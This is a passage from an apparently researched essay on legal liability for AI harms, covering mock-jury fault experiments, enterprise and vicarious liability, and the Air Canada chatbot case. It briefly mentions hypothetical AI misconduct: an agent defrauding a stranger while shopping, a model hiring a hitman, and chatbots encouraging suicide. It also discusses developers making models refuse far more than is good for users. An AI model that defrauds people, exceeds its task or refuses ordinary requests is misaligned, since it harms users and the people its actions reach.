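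For the leaked manuscript, three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed from the allocation, one participant added its whole share to the deployer's. Another increased the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so the deployer ended up with less fault than before. Under the common rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would receive $15,000 less after the third participant's change.

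In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user when the AI option was removed, instead of giving it all to the company that deployed it. That figure includes people who raised everyone's share in proportion. The victim or user gained more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI favors the company, because relying on the higher one means assuming that the company should absorb the AI's entire share, which many people reject. Some of the 27% may also reflect inconsistent answering, since every participant lost the AI option and no comparison group answered twice with it available.

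The same experiment shows that people don't automatically blame a company. In two scenarios the researchers gave the deployer no causal role, and 88% of the answers they checked assigned it no fault. People might also blame the pharmacy customer, since participants put about 64% of the fault on the man who followed the weight-loss plan. However, he had ignored advice to see a doctor, and the customer had no such warning. Valerie Hans's research on real juries, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people.

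In a final round, some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on payment. One was joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full award from any one of the parties at fault. Participants could see the amounts change as they typed. Only 10 of 258 answers under these rules crossed the threshold where the payment changed sharply, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. People who crossed it usually gave a new reason about the facts and didn't mention the money.

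Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of AI without tempting jurors to invent fault, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate temptation. The proposal also wouldn't help a victim who was assigned the machine's share herself, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers. Real jurors deliberate and hear lawyers argue about these questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to verdicts.

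### Whether a human-like chatbot shields its company

Many chatbots have names and personalities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". This would work only if presenting a chatbot as human-like led people to blame the machine more and the company less.

Joo found good evidence that people blame an AI more when it seems human, and weak evidence that they then blame the company less. In the experiment about violent videos, half of the 101 participants read about an AI called Tony who likes to play guitar, and half read about a plain algorithm. Tony got 10% of the responsibility and the algorithm 6%. The company's share was 23% with Tony and 29% with the algorithm, a difference that only just passed a lenient statistical test. In another experiment, 163 participants rated each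 party separately, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100%. The human-like AI again got more blame, but the company's rating didn't fall. It was 6.0 out of 7 with the human-like AI and 5.6 without, which is not a reliable difference. Joo collected these data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Wording alone seems to matter even less. Petersen and Almor wrote one version of their story in which Dr. A.I. "made an error" and another in which it was more like a tool. The average ratings hardly differed, and the company's was slightly higher in the version that made the AI sound like an agent. A statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI did find shifts from the company to the machine, but given these averages, the evidence is thin. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with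 815 participants. Before and after reading several pages about AI in either human-like or neutral language, people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The language had little or no effect on their views, while a separate text about the dangers of AI changed them substantially. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found at most a weak link between seeing AI as human-like and blaming it.

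So a company probably can't escape blame just by giving its chatbot a name. These experiments used short texts, however, and someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every day for a year might react differently. The risk that a company escapes blame this way may also be greater in court than in public opinion. The public can fully blame both the chatbot and the company, but jurors often have to divide a fixed total of blame, and Joo's company benefited when participants had to do the same.

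### Whether people would be satisfied if the company paid

People are willing to treat a company as a wrongdoer. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants rated the same act about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot had done it, which suggests that List's view of companies as agents is compatible with ordinary thinking. In a later study by Lima and others, which Nguyen and colleagues summarize, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

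People who want the company to pay may not be satisfied once it has. Lima and colleagues left open whether punishing the manufacturer would weaken the wish to punish the machine. A direct test would describe the same injury to all participants, vary whether the company had paid and whether it had admitted fault, and then ask how much blame remained. Petersen and Almor, Carro and Lagnado, and Nguyen and colleagues all asked participants who was responsible but did not vary whether anyone had paid.

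Interviews suggest that money might not be enough for users who have been harmed. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports what users of companion chatbots said about harm they had experienced and who should deal with it. One said that support staff, forums and developers had all dismissed the complaint. Many suspected that the companies' safety measures were there for appearances or to limit liability. A few users' accounts can't show how common this suspicion is, but a company that pays promptly and explains nothing could easily strengthen it.

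## Enterprise liability, under which the business pays without proof of fault

Under enterprise liability, a business pays for the injuries characteristic of its activity. Nobody has to divide fault among a victim, a company, a user and a machine, as the mock jurors did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The rule is much older than AI, and its supporters defend it on two grounds, prevention and fairness.

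### From factory accidents to an exploding bottle

In the nineteenth century, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine had to prove the employer had been negligent, and often lost the case if the worker or a colleague had been careless too. Most states replaced this system with workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. The employer pays fixed benefits for any injury "arising out of and in the course of employment", whoever was at fault. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer for the larger sum a jury might award.

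Similar reasoning appeared in a California Supreme Court case about a consumer product, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut nerves and muscles in her hand. She couldn't point to anything the bottler had done wrong. The bottler showed that it checked the gas pressure and inspected the glass, and an engineer from a bottle manufacturer testified that the industry's tests on sample bottles were almost infallible. The majority reasoned from this testimony that, if good tests existed, a bottle would not ordinarily explode unless someone had been careless, so the jury could infer negligence.

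Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but he thought the court was imposing strict liability under another name, since a jury could find negligence whatever precautions the company proved it had taken. He wanted to say openly that a manufacturer owes damages when its defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A manufacturer, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while an injury may ruin the person who suffers it. Geistfeld (2003), in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, credits Traynor with giving important judicial support to enterprise liability, which scholars known as the Legal Realists had developed.

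Traynor wrote that however haphazardly such injuries strike, "the risk of their occurrence is a constant risk and a general one". Matthias thought that knowing how often elevators fail doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular failure. The rate is enough for Traynor's purposes, because a company can use it to insure against injuries without knowing which bottle will explode. Traynor still required a defect, which is the basis of product liability. Pure enterprise liability, like workers' compensation, requires only that the injury came from the business.

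### Prevention and fairness

Guido Calabresi made the economic case in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them by charging accidents to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce that total most cheaply. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he argued that courts only have to decide who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result, not which precautions were worth taking. A judge may not know whether another month of safety training would have been worthwhile, but can see that a developer is better placed to find out than a pharmacy customer is. A company that pays for every injury also has a reason to look for precautions that no injured person's lawyer would think of, such as a training method that doesn't exist yet.

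In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997), Gregory Keating argued that fairness requires those who profit from a risk to pay for the injuries it causes. A business and its customers gain from a risky activity, while the injuries fall on a few people. The business can spread the cost of those injuries among everyone who gains, through its prices and profits. This argument would hold even if making the business pay prevented no accidents.

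Adding a few cents to everyone's bill seems fairer than leaving the whole loss with the pharmacy customer. The chatbot gave her a quick answer at no charge, but she gained no more from it than thousands of other customers did, and she alone was hurt. Keating's argument is weaker against a volunteer who publishes a model's weights and earns nothing, because the volunteer has no customers to share the cost with.

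### Why the rule needs no culprit

Under enterprise liability, the company would owe the customer money even if all of Matthias's premises about control and knowledge were true, because neither her injury nor its connection with the company's activity depends on what anyone could have predicted. The court also doesn't have to resolve the unsettled question of what reasonable care means for a chatbot.

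Enterprise liability seems to leave the gap in blame where it was. Keating gives a partial answer in *Strict Liability Wrongs* (2014), where he argues that some wrongs consist of harming someone and then failing to repair the harm. On that view, a careful pharmacy chain whose chatbot's answer harms a customer wrongs that customer only if it refuses to pay. This still doesn't make anyone to blame for the answer itself, but it gives a reason for the chain to pay rather than taxpayers.

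### Proposals for cars and hospitals

David Vladeck proposed a version of enterprise liability for driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He was concerned with crashes that nobody can explain, where the injured person can't show what was defective or whether the carmaker, the software designer or the supplier of a sensor was at fault. Vladeck suggested treating these companies as a common enterprise, a concept he took from consumer protection law, and holding them jointly liable. They could then divide the damages among themselves.

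Chan (2022), in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, extends the idea to doctors, hospitals and the makers of medical AI as a response to the responsibility gap. A Pennsylvania lawsuit over a surgical robot, which Chan discusses, shows how hard it can be to prove a defect. The trial court refused to hear a physician experienced in robotic surgery because he lacked technical knowledge of that machine. Under common enterprise liability, the patient wouldn't need an expert to identify the party at fault.

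Chan expects enterprise liability to give everyone involved a strong incentive to be careful, but that depends on how they divide the cost of claims. If a doctor, a hospital and a developer each pay a third of every claim, the developer saves only a third of the cost of an injury it prevents. They can agree by contract to make whoever was at fault pay, but only if they can tell afterward who that was, which is the question the rule was supposed to avoid.

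An alternative is to make one business responsible for the risk. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, point out that the same medical system can perform very differently from place to place, which makes it hard for existing tort rules to encourage safe use. They would apply enterprise liability to the hospital if it has the information it needs to monitor the system. If the developer keeps that information secret, the developer would be liable instead. The same test would suit the pharmacy chain, which knows its customers but may know little about how the developer trained the model.

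In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that legislatures, rather than courts, establish a manufacturer-financed fund to pay for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. The fund would replace lawsuits over those injuries once such vehicles became common. Abraham has not extended this proposal to all AI. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), he and Sharkey think that conventional tort rules can handle many AI injuries, including some caused by chatbots, and recommend different rules for different uses. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes blanket strict liability.

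### Logue's three conditions

Kyle Logue, a law professor, tries to say which AI injuries call for enterprise liability. In March 2026, Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, set out three conditions:

1. The AI business is the cheapest cost avoider that liability can deter.
2. Consumers don't respond to the risk. They misjudge it, and their health and disability insurers charge them the same whether or not they use risky AI products.
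3. The residual risk, meaning the injuries that remain despite sensible precautions, strikes people separately, so insurers can pool it and the business can include the cost in its price.

The first condition depends on whether consumers can be deterred, even if they could have prevented the harm. The pharmacy customer could have avoided her injury with a five-minute call to a pharmacist, which may be cheaper than any improvement to the model. But she had no reason to call, because she believed the chatbot's answer. Calling consumers undeterrable is slightly overstated, since even insured people want to avoid the pain of an injury. The condition is still plausible for chatbots, because people can't guard against a mistake they don't recognize.

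Logue thinks physical injuries from AI generally meet all three conditions. He proposes a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation, under which manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising out of the use of AI systems. An agency would decide claims and award scheduled amounts for financial losses and losses such as pain. The statute would bar injured people from bringing state tort claims for anything it covers. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), which compares policies for AI agents, associates tort liability with assigning blame and no-fault compensation with getting help to victims quickly.

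An agency that only checks whether an injury qualifies can provide relief quickly, but it has no reason to look through a company's emails. Ramakrishnan cites research in which the reputational risk of litigation deterred misconduct more effectively than the payments did. If the same is true of AI companies, Logue's statute could compensate more people but put less pressure on companies to be careful.

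According to The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, technology lobbyists contend that strict liability would make it hard or impossible for US companies to innovate. Logue predicts that it would strengthen incentives for innovation that improves safety. Both could be right about different products, since a company that has to pay for injuries has more reason to invent a safer chatbot and less reason to release a risky one.

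### Financial advice, psychological harm and suicide

Logue excludes financial and legal AI, mainly because of the third condition. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people sensible advice to hold a broad mix of shares, and the market then falls by 30%. They all lose money at once. A company that had to cover these losses would be insuring its customers against a market crash, which it can neither prevent nor insure. Logue would instead hold financial AI to a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty, with strict liability only for failures of execution, such as buying shares when the customer said to sell.

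This reasoning fits investment advice better than legal advice. If a chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for answering an eviction suit, their losses don't depend on the market, and lawyers already buy insurance against such mistakes. A better reason for excluding legal advice is that people can lose a case despite good advice, so someone would have to estimate whether each person would have won with good advice.

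Medical chatbots don't fully meet the third condition either. A factory accident usually injures one worker, but one model answers every customer and may repeat a mistake about a pair of medicines to everyone who asks. These injuries are still easier to insure than a market crash, because few customers take any particular pair and the company can correct the answer after the first report. Injuries from general-purpose chatbots are harder to insure because, Ramakrishnan argues, nobody can foresee all the ways people will use or modify the models. The third condition is therefore a reason to put liability on a deployer with a narrow service, such as the pharmacy chain, rather than on the developer of a general-purpose model.

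Logue's statute applies to physical injuries, and his examples are vehicles, medical AI and robots. Its wording could also cover a suicide that a chatbot encouraged, since death is a physical injury. The first two conditions seem to hold, since a developer can look for signs of distress and change how its chatbot responds, and a person in crisis is unlikely to weigh the risks of using one. The third is less certain, because Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* finds that existing insurance has deficiencies in covering the mental, emotional and physical injuries that conversations with AI can cause.

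Logue's statute would not cover a user who suffers a breakdown but no bodily injury. Workers' compensation has a similar limit. Most states pay when a workplace injury leads to a mental disturbance and then to suicide, but many restrict claims for psychological injury alone. Exclusion isn't always worse, because the user would keep the right to sue, while a covered family would receive the scheduled amount and could not sue for more. But negligence law compensates emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the user's right to sue may be of little use.

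### Whether injured people would pay twice

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld (2026) doubts that enterprise liability would benefit the people it is meant to protect. Many injured people already have health insurance, so when a company's liability insurer also pays for their medical treatment, the two policies cover the same loss. Customers pay for the health insurance through their premiums and for the liability insurance through higher prices. Strict liability would greatly increase the number of these duplicate payments.

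Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbots injure 100 people a year, at a cost of $50,000 each, and none of them can prove negligence. Strict liability would lead companies to take more care, reducing the number to 90 and saving $500,000. But if compensating each of the 90 through the company costs $10,000 more than relying on their own insurance, the extra cost is $900,000, and customers as a group are $400,000 worse off. If strict liability instead cut the injuries to 50, it would save $2.5 million at an extra cost of $500,000, and customers would be $2 million better off.

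Logue's point about health insurers bears on the first of these amounts, the safety benefit. Car insurers charge reckless drivers more, but health insurers don't charge people more for taking medical advice from a chatbot, so health insurance pays for the injury without giving anyone a reason to prevent it. This doesn't refute Geistfeld, who accepts that strict liability might reduce risk and asks whether the reduction is worth the price. But relying on health insurance means that pressure on companies would have to come from negligence suits, regulators or bad publicity. Chatbots are too new for good estimates of either amount.

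Some of the duplication is also avoidable. The two policies overlap only in part, because health insurance doesn't replace lost wages and some people have no health insurance. Where they do overlap, the health insurer can often reclaim its money from the damages, although doing so costs something. Workers' compensation avoids more of the duplication, because health policies usually exclude injuries at work, so only the employer's insurer pays. Logue's statute could copy this arrangement. It would work well for a crash involving a driverless car, but less well for the pharmacy customer, who may arrive at a hospital with an unexplained bleed and never mention that a chatbot had called her medicines safe. Subtracting whatever her health insurance paid from what the company owes would be cheaper, but the company would then no longer bear the full cost of the injury, and much of Logue's case depends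 on its doing so.

### The American Law Institute's project

Geistfeld is also a reporter, one of the scholars in charge of drafting, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. Ramakrishnan is now the other reporter. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts often follow its summaries of the law, so the project could influence many American judges. The institute's council approved the project in October 2024, according to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Participants include judges, professors, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

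The Institute has not published proposed rules. It scheduled a June 2026 meeting on a draft, but only members and participants can read the drafts. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits the project to bodily injury and property damage, so the project would cover the pharmacy customer but not someone whose harm was purely emotional. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists opaque decisions and the division of responsibility among developers and deployers as hard questions but does not answer them.

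The method makes a broad no-fault rule unlikely. Geistfeld describes the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require", according to Ballard Spahr's account of a podcast interview, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). Both reporters have also criticized general strict liability in their own articles, Geistfeld because of insurance costs and Ramakrishnan because it could suppress useful services. Those articles don't bind the Institute, which might still endorse strict liability for particular kinds of injury.

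### Which injuries arise out of a conversation

Enterprise liability would make the pharmacy customer's case much simpler. She would have to show that the chatbot told her the combination was safe, that she took it for that reason, and that it injured her. She wouldn't need the chain's test results or the developer's emails. Under Vladeck's and Chan's approach, she could collect from either company. The companies could agree by contract in advance which of them would ultimately pay, and it would make sense to choose the one that can prevent the mistake more cheaply.

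Her case is easy because the answer was plainly false and the injury followed directly from it. To decide harder cases, a court or agency would need a test for which injuries "arise out of" a conversation. Workers' compensation law uses the same phrase, and American courts have interpreted it in more than one way. If lightning strikes a roofer, the employer pays under the increased-risk test if working on a roof made a strike more likely. Under the more generous positional-risk test, the employer pays if the job put the roofer where the lightning struck. In slightly different versions of the pharmacy case, whether the business pays can depend on which test applies.

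| What happened | If the conversation only has to be a necessary step | If the chatbot has to have raised the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wrongly called two medicines safe together, and they injured her | The company pays | The company pays |
| It correctly called them safe, and she had a rare allergic reaction | The company pays if she would not otherwise have taken them | The company probably doesn't pay |
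| It wrongly warned her off a medicine she needed, and she had a stroke | The company pays if the medicine would have prevented it | The company pays |
| It correctly stated the maximum dose, and she used the figure to harm herself | The company pays if she would not have done so without it | Disputed |

The necessary-step test goes too far because it would make the company an insurer of the medicines themselves. Ramakrishnan gives a more extreme example, in which a user truthfully tells a chatbot that he is a lawyer researching liability for AI. He and the chatbot discuss how a chatbot might respond to someone who is depressed, and he later uses a fact from the conversation to take his own life. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, and most people would probably agree.

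The increased-risk test is more sensible, but it requires comparing the chatbot with what the customer would have done without it. The pharmacy customer might have asked a pharmacist, searched the web, or taken the pills without asking anyone. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than a web search but more than a pharmacist raises the risk for some customers and lowers it for others. The comparison is even harder for suicide, because a popular chatbot has so many users that some will die by suicide whatever it tells them, and the transcript may not show whether a conversation made any difference.

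Companies could be made to pay only when a chatbot's answer was wrong, but courts would then have to decide what counts as wrong. Ramakrishnan describes a chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, and the patient dies. If "wrong" means untrue, the company pays even though an excellent doctor might have said the same thing. If it means that a competent adviser would not have said it, the court is back to judging conduct against a standard of care, as it does under negligence. Exploding bottles and car crashes don't raise this problem, because people can recognize them as accidents without deciding what counts as good advice.

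The choice also affects what chatbots will say. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, but received only part of the benefit of useful answers, it might make the model refuse far more often than is good for users. A pharmacy chain with a pharmacist on duty can refuse with little harm to anyone, but a worried parent who is refused an answer at two in the morning may have nobody else to ask.

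Defenders of strict liability traditionally reply that a business should close if it can't pay for the damage it does, as an English court said in 1880 in a case about a dangerous machine. Others, including the economist Steven Shavell, would keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because even a heavily subsidized developer would save money by blocking each risky answer. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answers, and he doubts that a legislature could design such a subsidy. His objection is a serious one to making developers pay for every injury connected with a conversation, but it is much weaker against making them pay for plainly false answers, which benefit nobody.

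A statute could therefore start with a list. The federal vaccine injury compensation program has a table of injuries and time limits, and it presumes that the vaccine was the cause if a claim matches the table. A similar table for chatbots might include any answer that contradicts a medicine's official label, if the injury that the label warns about follows within a set time. The pharmacy customer would qualify without proving carelessness. This would work for drug interactions because the labels already exist, but there is no comparable reference for what a companion chatbot should have told a lonely user over six months of conversation.

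## Vicarious liability, which treats the chatbot like an employee

If a pharmacist had carelessly told the customer that her two medicines were safe together, the pharmacy chain would owe her damages, however well it had chosen and trained him. This is vicarious liability, which makes one party, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. Several legal scholars want to treat AI systems similarly. Like enterprise liability, the rule would make even a careful company pay, but only if a human adviser would have been at fault for giving the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot correctly called the medicines safe and the customer had a rare allergic reaction, the chain would owe nothing.

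### What an employer has to pay for

The injured person has to show that the employee wronged her, that he was working for the company, and that the wrong was closely enough connected with his work. She doesn't have to show that the company itself did anything wrong. A claim over a pharmacist's careless advice at the counter easily meets all three conditions, since advising customers is his job.

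The connection with the work is harder to judge when an employee does something the employer never wanted. Courts traditionally held employers liable for acts the employers had authorized and for improper ways of doing those acts. A delivery driver who speeds is doing his job badly, so his employer is liable. This test is less helpful when the conduct has nothing to do with the job.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) was such a case. The Coast Guard ship *Tamaroa* was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn for repairs when a drunken sailor, returning late at night from shore leave, turned some wheels on the drydock wall. Judge Henry Friendly explained that the wheels opened valves that flooded tanks on one side of the drydock, and the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. Operating the valves was not part of a seaman's duties, as Open Casebook's *Ira S. Bushey & Sons,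 Inc. v. United States* points out. The government still had to pay because, according to Red Hook WaterStories' *Ira Bushey Vs. USA (1968)*, employers should expect such risks. A crew that sleeps aboard a ship in somebody else's drydock will occasionally damage the drydock, even if nobody could have predicted that this sailor would turn those wheels.

The Supreme Court of Canada turned this idea into a test in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). A nonprofit foundation ran homes for emotionally troubled children, where the staff did everything a parent would do, including bathing the children and putting them to bed. The foundation made inquiries about Curry before hiring him and was told he was suitable. He was a pedophile, and Bazley was one of the children he abused. The court held the foundation liable because the job had given Curry parental power over the children and private access to them,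 which made the abuse more likely.

Under this test, an employer pays for an employee's unauthorized wrong if the business significantly created or increased the risk of it. A wrong committed at work during working hours isn't enough, because the employer would then become an involuntary insurer. Courts look at how much opportunity and power the job gave the employee, whether the wrong served the employer's aims, whether the work involved conflict or intimacy, and how vulnerable the victims were. The court thought it fair for whoever created the risk to bear the loss. It also thought that liability might lead organizations that care for children to take every possible precaution, not only those negligence law requires. It refused to exempt nonprofits, although a charity is usually less able than a business to pass the cost on to customers.

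These factors would weigh heavily against companion chatbot companies if courts applied them to AI, because these companies sell intimacy and some of their users are lonely or very young.

### Proposals to extend the rule to AI

In a 2020 article, Lior proposed treating an AI system as an agent and the people or companies behind it as its principals, meaning those on whose behalf it acts. In a 2024 essay, she defends this partly on the grounds of insurance and prevention, which are also used to justify enterprise liability. Lior would treat whoever can most affect what the system does as the principal. She expects this to be the developer at first, and more often the business operating the system as use spreads. If several companies share control, the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

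Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. This wouldn't matter much for a negligent answer, since courts judge carelessness by outward conduct, but it would matter for fraud, which requires a particular state of mind. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is unfounded because a system that pursues goals has intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. If a model hired a hitman, a court could easily conclude that a human who did the same would have committed an intentional wrong.

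Courts would need a standard for deciding when a chatbot was careless. Mihailis Diamantis proposed one in *Reasonable AI* (2025), and Ramakrishnan describes the general strategy as calling a model negligent if it performs below a suitable statistical baseline. Suppose pharmacists wrongly approve a dangerous combination once in 1,000 questions and a chatbot does so five times. The chatbot falls below the baseline, so the chain pays. If the chatbot made this mistake only once in 2,000 questions, it would count as reasonable, and the customer would get nothing even though her answer was just as wrong. Courts treat pharmacists differently, since a pharmacist with an excellent record can still be negligent for a single mistake.

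### Whether a chatbot can commit a legal wrong

The employer rule requires a wrongdoer, which is a difficulty for all these proposals. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that an AI system is legally property, so it has no duties to breach. A dog has no duties either, which is why people sue its owner.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same conclusion about English law in its July 2026 legal statement on liability for AI harms. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind courts, but they will probably find it persuasive, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

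The taskforce reasons that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI. If a pharmacist carelessly copied a chatbot's answer into an email to the customer, the pharmacy chain would have to pay for the pharmacist's mistake. If the chatbot answered the customer directly, she could not hold the chain liable under this rule.

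Another rule might, because some duties are non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes one remains liable after giving the task to someone else. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is one of these. Whittaker, who served on the expert group that supported the statement's authors, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a hospital trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the outside developer of an AI tool was at fault. According to Mishcon de Reya, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the tool. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the hospital may then be able to recover some of the money from a developer that was at fault. For patients, this would work much like vicarious liability, without requiring the law to treat the software as a person. It is less clear that a pharmacy chain owes the same kind of duty to someone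 who types a question into its website.

Lawmakers could also remove the obstacle. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Roman law held masters liable for their slaves' business dealings, although slaves were not legal persons. A master was liable in full if the slave acted on his orders, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave was managing one for him. The taskforce was describing existing English law, not proposing reforms, so its conclusion doesn't count against a statute that would base liability on whether a human who gave the chatbot's answer would have been liable. Ramakrishnan's objections are more serious, because they concern what would happen if courts applied that test.

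### Where the comparison with employees fails

Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks an AI agent to buy supplies for a party. While browsing, the agent gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. An employer normally isn't liable for what an employee does purely for his own purposes, so the stranger would have no vicarious claim against the user or the developer.

Lior denies that such cases can arise because, in her view, an AI system only carries out the purposes that people coded into it. That poorly describes a model that learned its behavior in training. But Ramakrishnan's example depends on a narrow version of the employer rule, since the drunken sailor wasn't serving any purpose of the Coast Guard's either. Under the *Bazley* test, a court would ask whether letting the agent spend money and deal with strangers had significantly increased the risk of fraud, and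 could well find that it had.

The comparison fails more clearly when a model has left its developer's control. Suppose a developer puts a model on a public website without training it to avoid harmful statements. Someone downloads it and asks it a question, and it falsely answers that a man is a convicted arsonist. The model is no longer acting for the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the model to a young man who got job training from a charity and later commits a wrong while working for someone else. The man accused of arson plausibly deserves a claim, but it would have to rest on the developer's own carelessness.

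In another example, a user's conversation with one of a company's models shows that she is probably suicidal, and the model keeps the conversation in memory. A week later, she opens a different model on the same website and asks it about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The first model would arguably have been negligent to answer, but the second had no record of the earlier conversation, so the company is less likely to be vicariously liable. Ramakrishnan objects that the morally important question is whether the company could and should have watched for warning signs and made all its models respond to them, not which model she opened.

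The same thing can happen with human staff. If a customer mentions her blood thinner to one pharmacist and asks another for advice a week later, the second pharmacist may be blameless while the pharmacy chain is at fault for keeping no record. The customer can sue the chain for its own negligence, and so could the chatbot user. The example shows that vicarious liability can't replace negligence liability, but it is a weak argument against having both.

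Ramakrishnan thinks making developers liable for both their own carelessness and the model's would distort their choices. Suppose a developer wants to keep criminals from using a model's hacking skills. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or offer the skills only to users whose identity it has checked. If it also has to pay for the model's carelessness, it has some reason to choose the training, even if checking identities would prevent more harm. The rule would favor making models behave well over controlling who uses them. This might encourage work on alignment, but either precaution is equally good for a potential victim if it prevents the hacking.

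### When a model counts as negligent

Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could tell when a model has been negligent. A model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a judge could examine. Its output can also be wrong because of something the developer did, even if the model behaved sensibly. For example, a model that invents the claim that a poisonous mushroom is edible resembles a careless professional. But if it took the claim from a faulty database that its developer supplied, a court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability could depend on that.

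A statistical baseline avoids questions about reasoning, but it requires something to compare the model with. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness. The model's error rate is practically the same as the profession's, so the model can hardly fall below the professional standard, and a patient it harms has no vicarious claim against the developer. For some tasks, there is no human comparison. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house, malfunctions and burns it down. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but would have to choose between those with the same design, the same computing power or the same kind of job. He sees no principled way to choose.

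These problems are smaller for a narrow service. Pharmacists answer questions about combining medicines every day, and researchers can ask pharmacists and a chatbot the same questions. But comparing their answers would become less useful if the pharmacists started to rely on the chatbot.

### Fraud and severe distress

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one significant advantage over negligence law, which usually gives no remedy for purely financial loss between strangers. This is why the consumer in his earlier example could not recover from the developer of a fraudulent sales chatbot. He illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader for letting it escape. Existing negligence doctrine treats the trader and a company that carelessly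 released a fraudulent chatbot alike, though most people would see a great difference between them.

Emotional harm and loss of liberty raise the same problem. A child might suffer severe distress because a chatbot drew him into sexual conversations, or a store's security system might detain an innocent shopper. If an employee defrauded a customer or locked up a shopper, the victim could sue for an intentional wrong, and the employer would often be liable too. Holding developers liable in the same way for what their models do would give most of these victims a remedy.

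Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence law, so that developers had a duty to take care not to release systems that commit fraud and similar wrongs. New York's highest court did something comparable in 2023, when it allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. Courts could also impose such duties on companies that don't resemble the chatbot's employer, such as a testing firm that grossly failed to check for the danger. But victims would still have to show that someone had been careless. A customer defrauded by a chatbot despite its developer's best efforts would therefore have no claim under Ramakrishnan's proposal, although she would have one under vicarious liability.

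### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but it linked to another page on the site that contradicted this. Moffatt paid the regular fare and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia and claimed 880 Canadian dollars.

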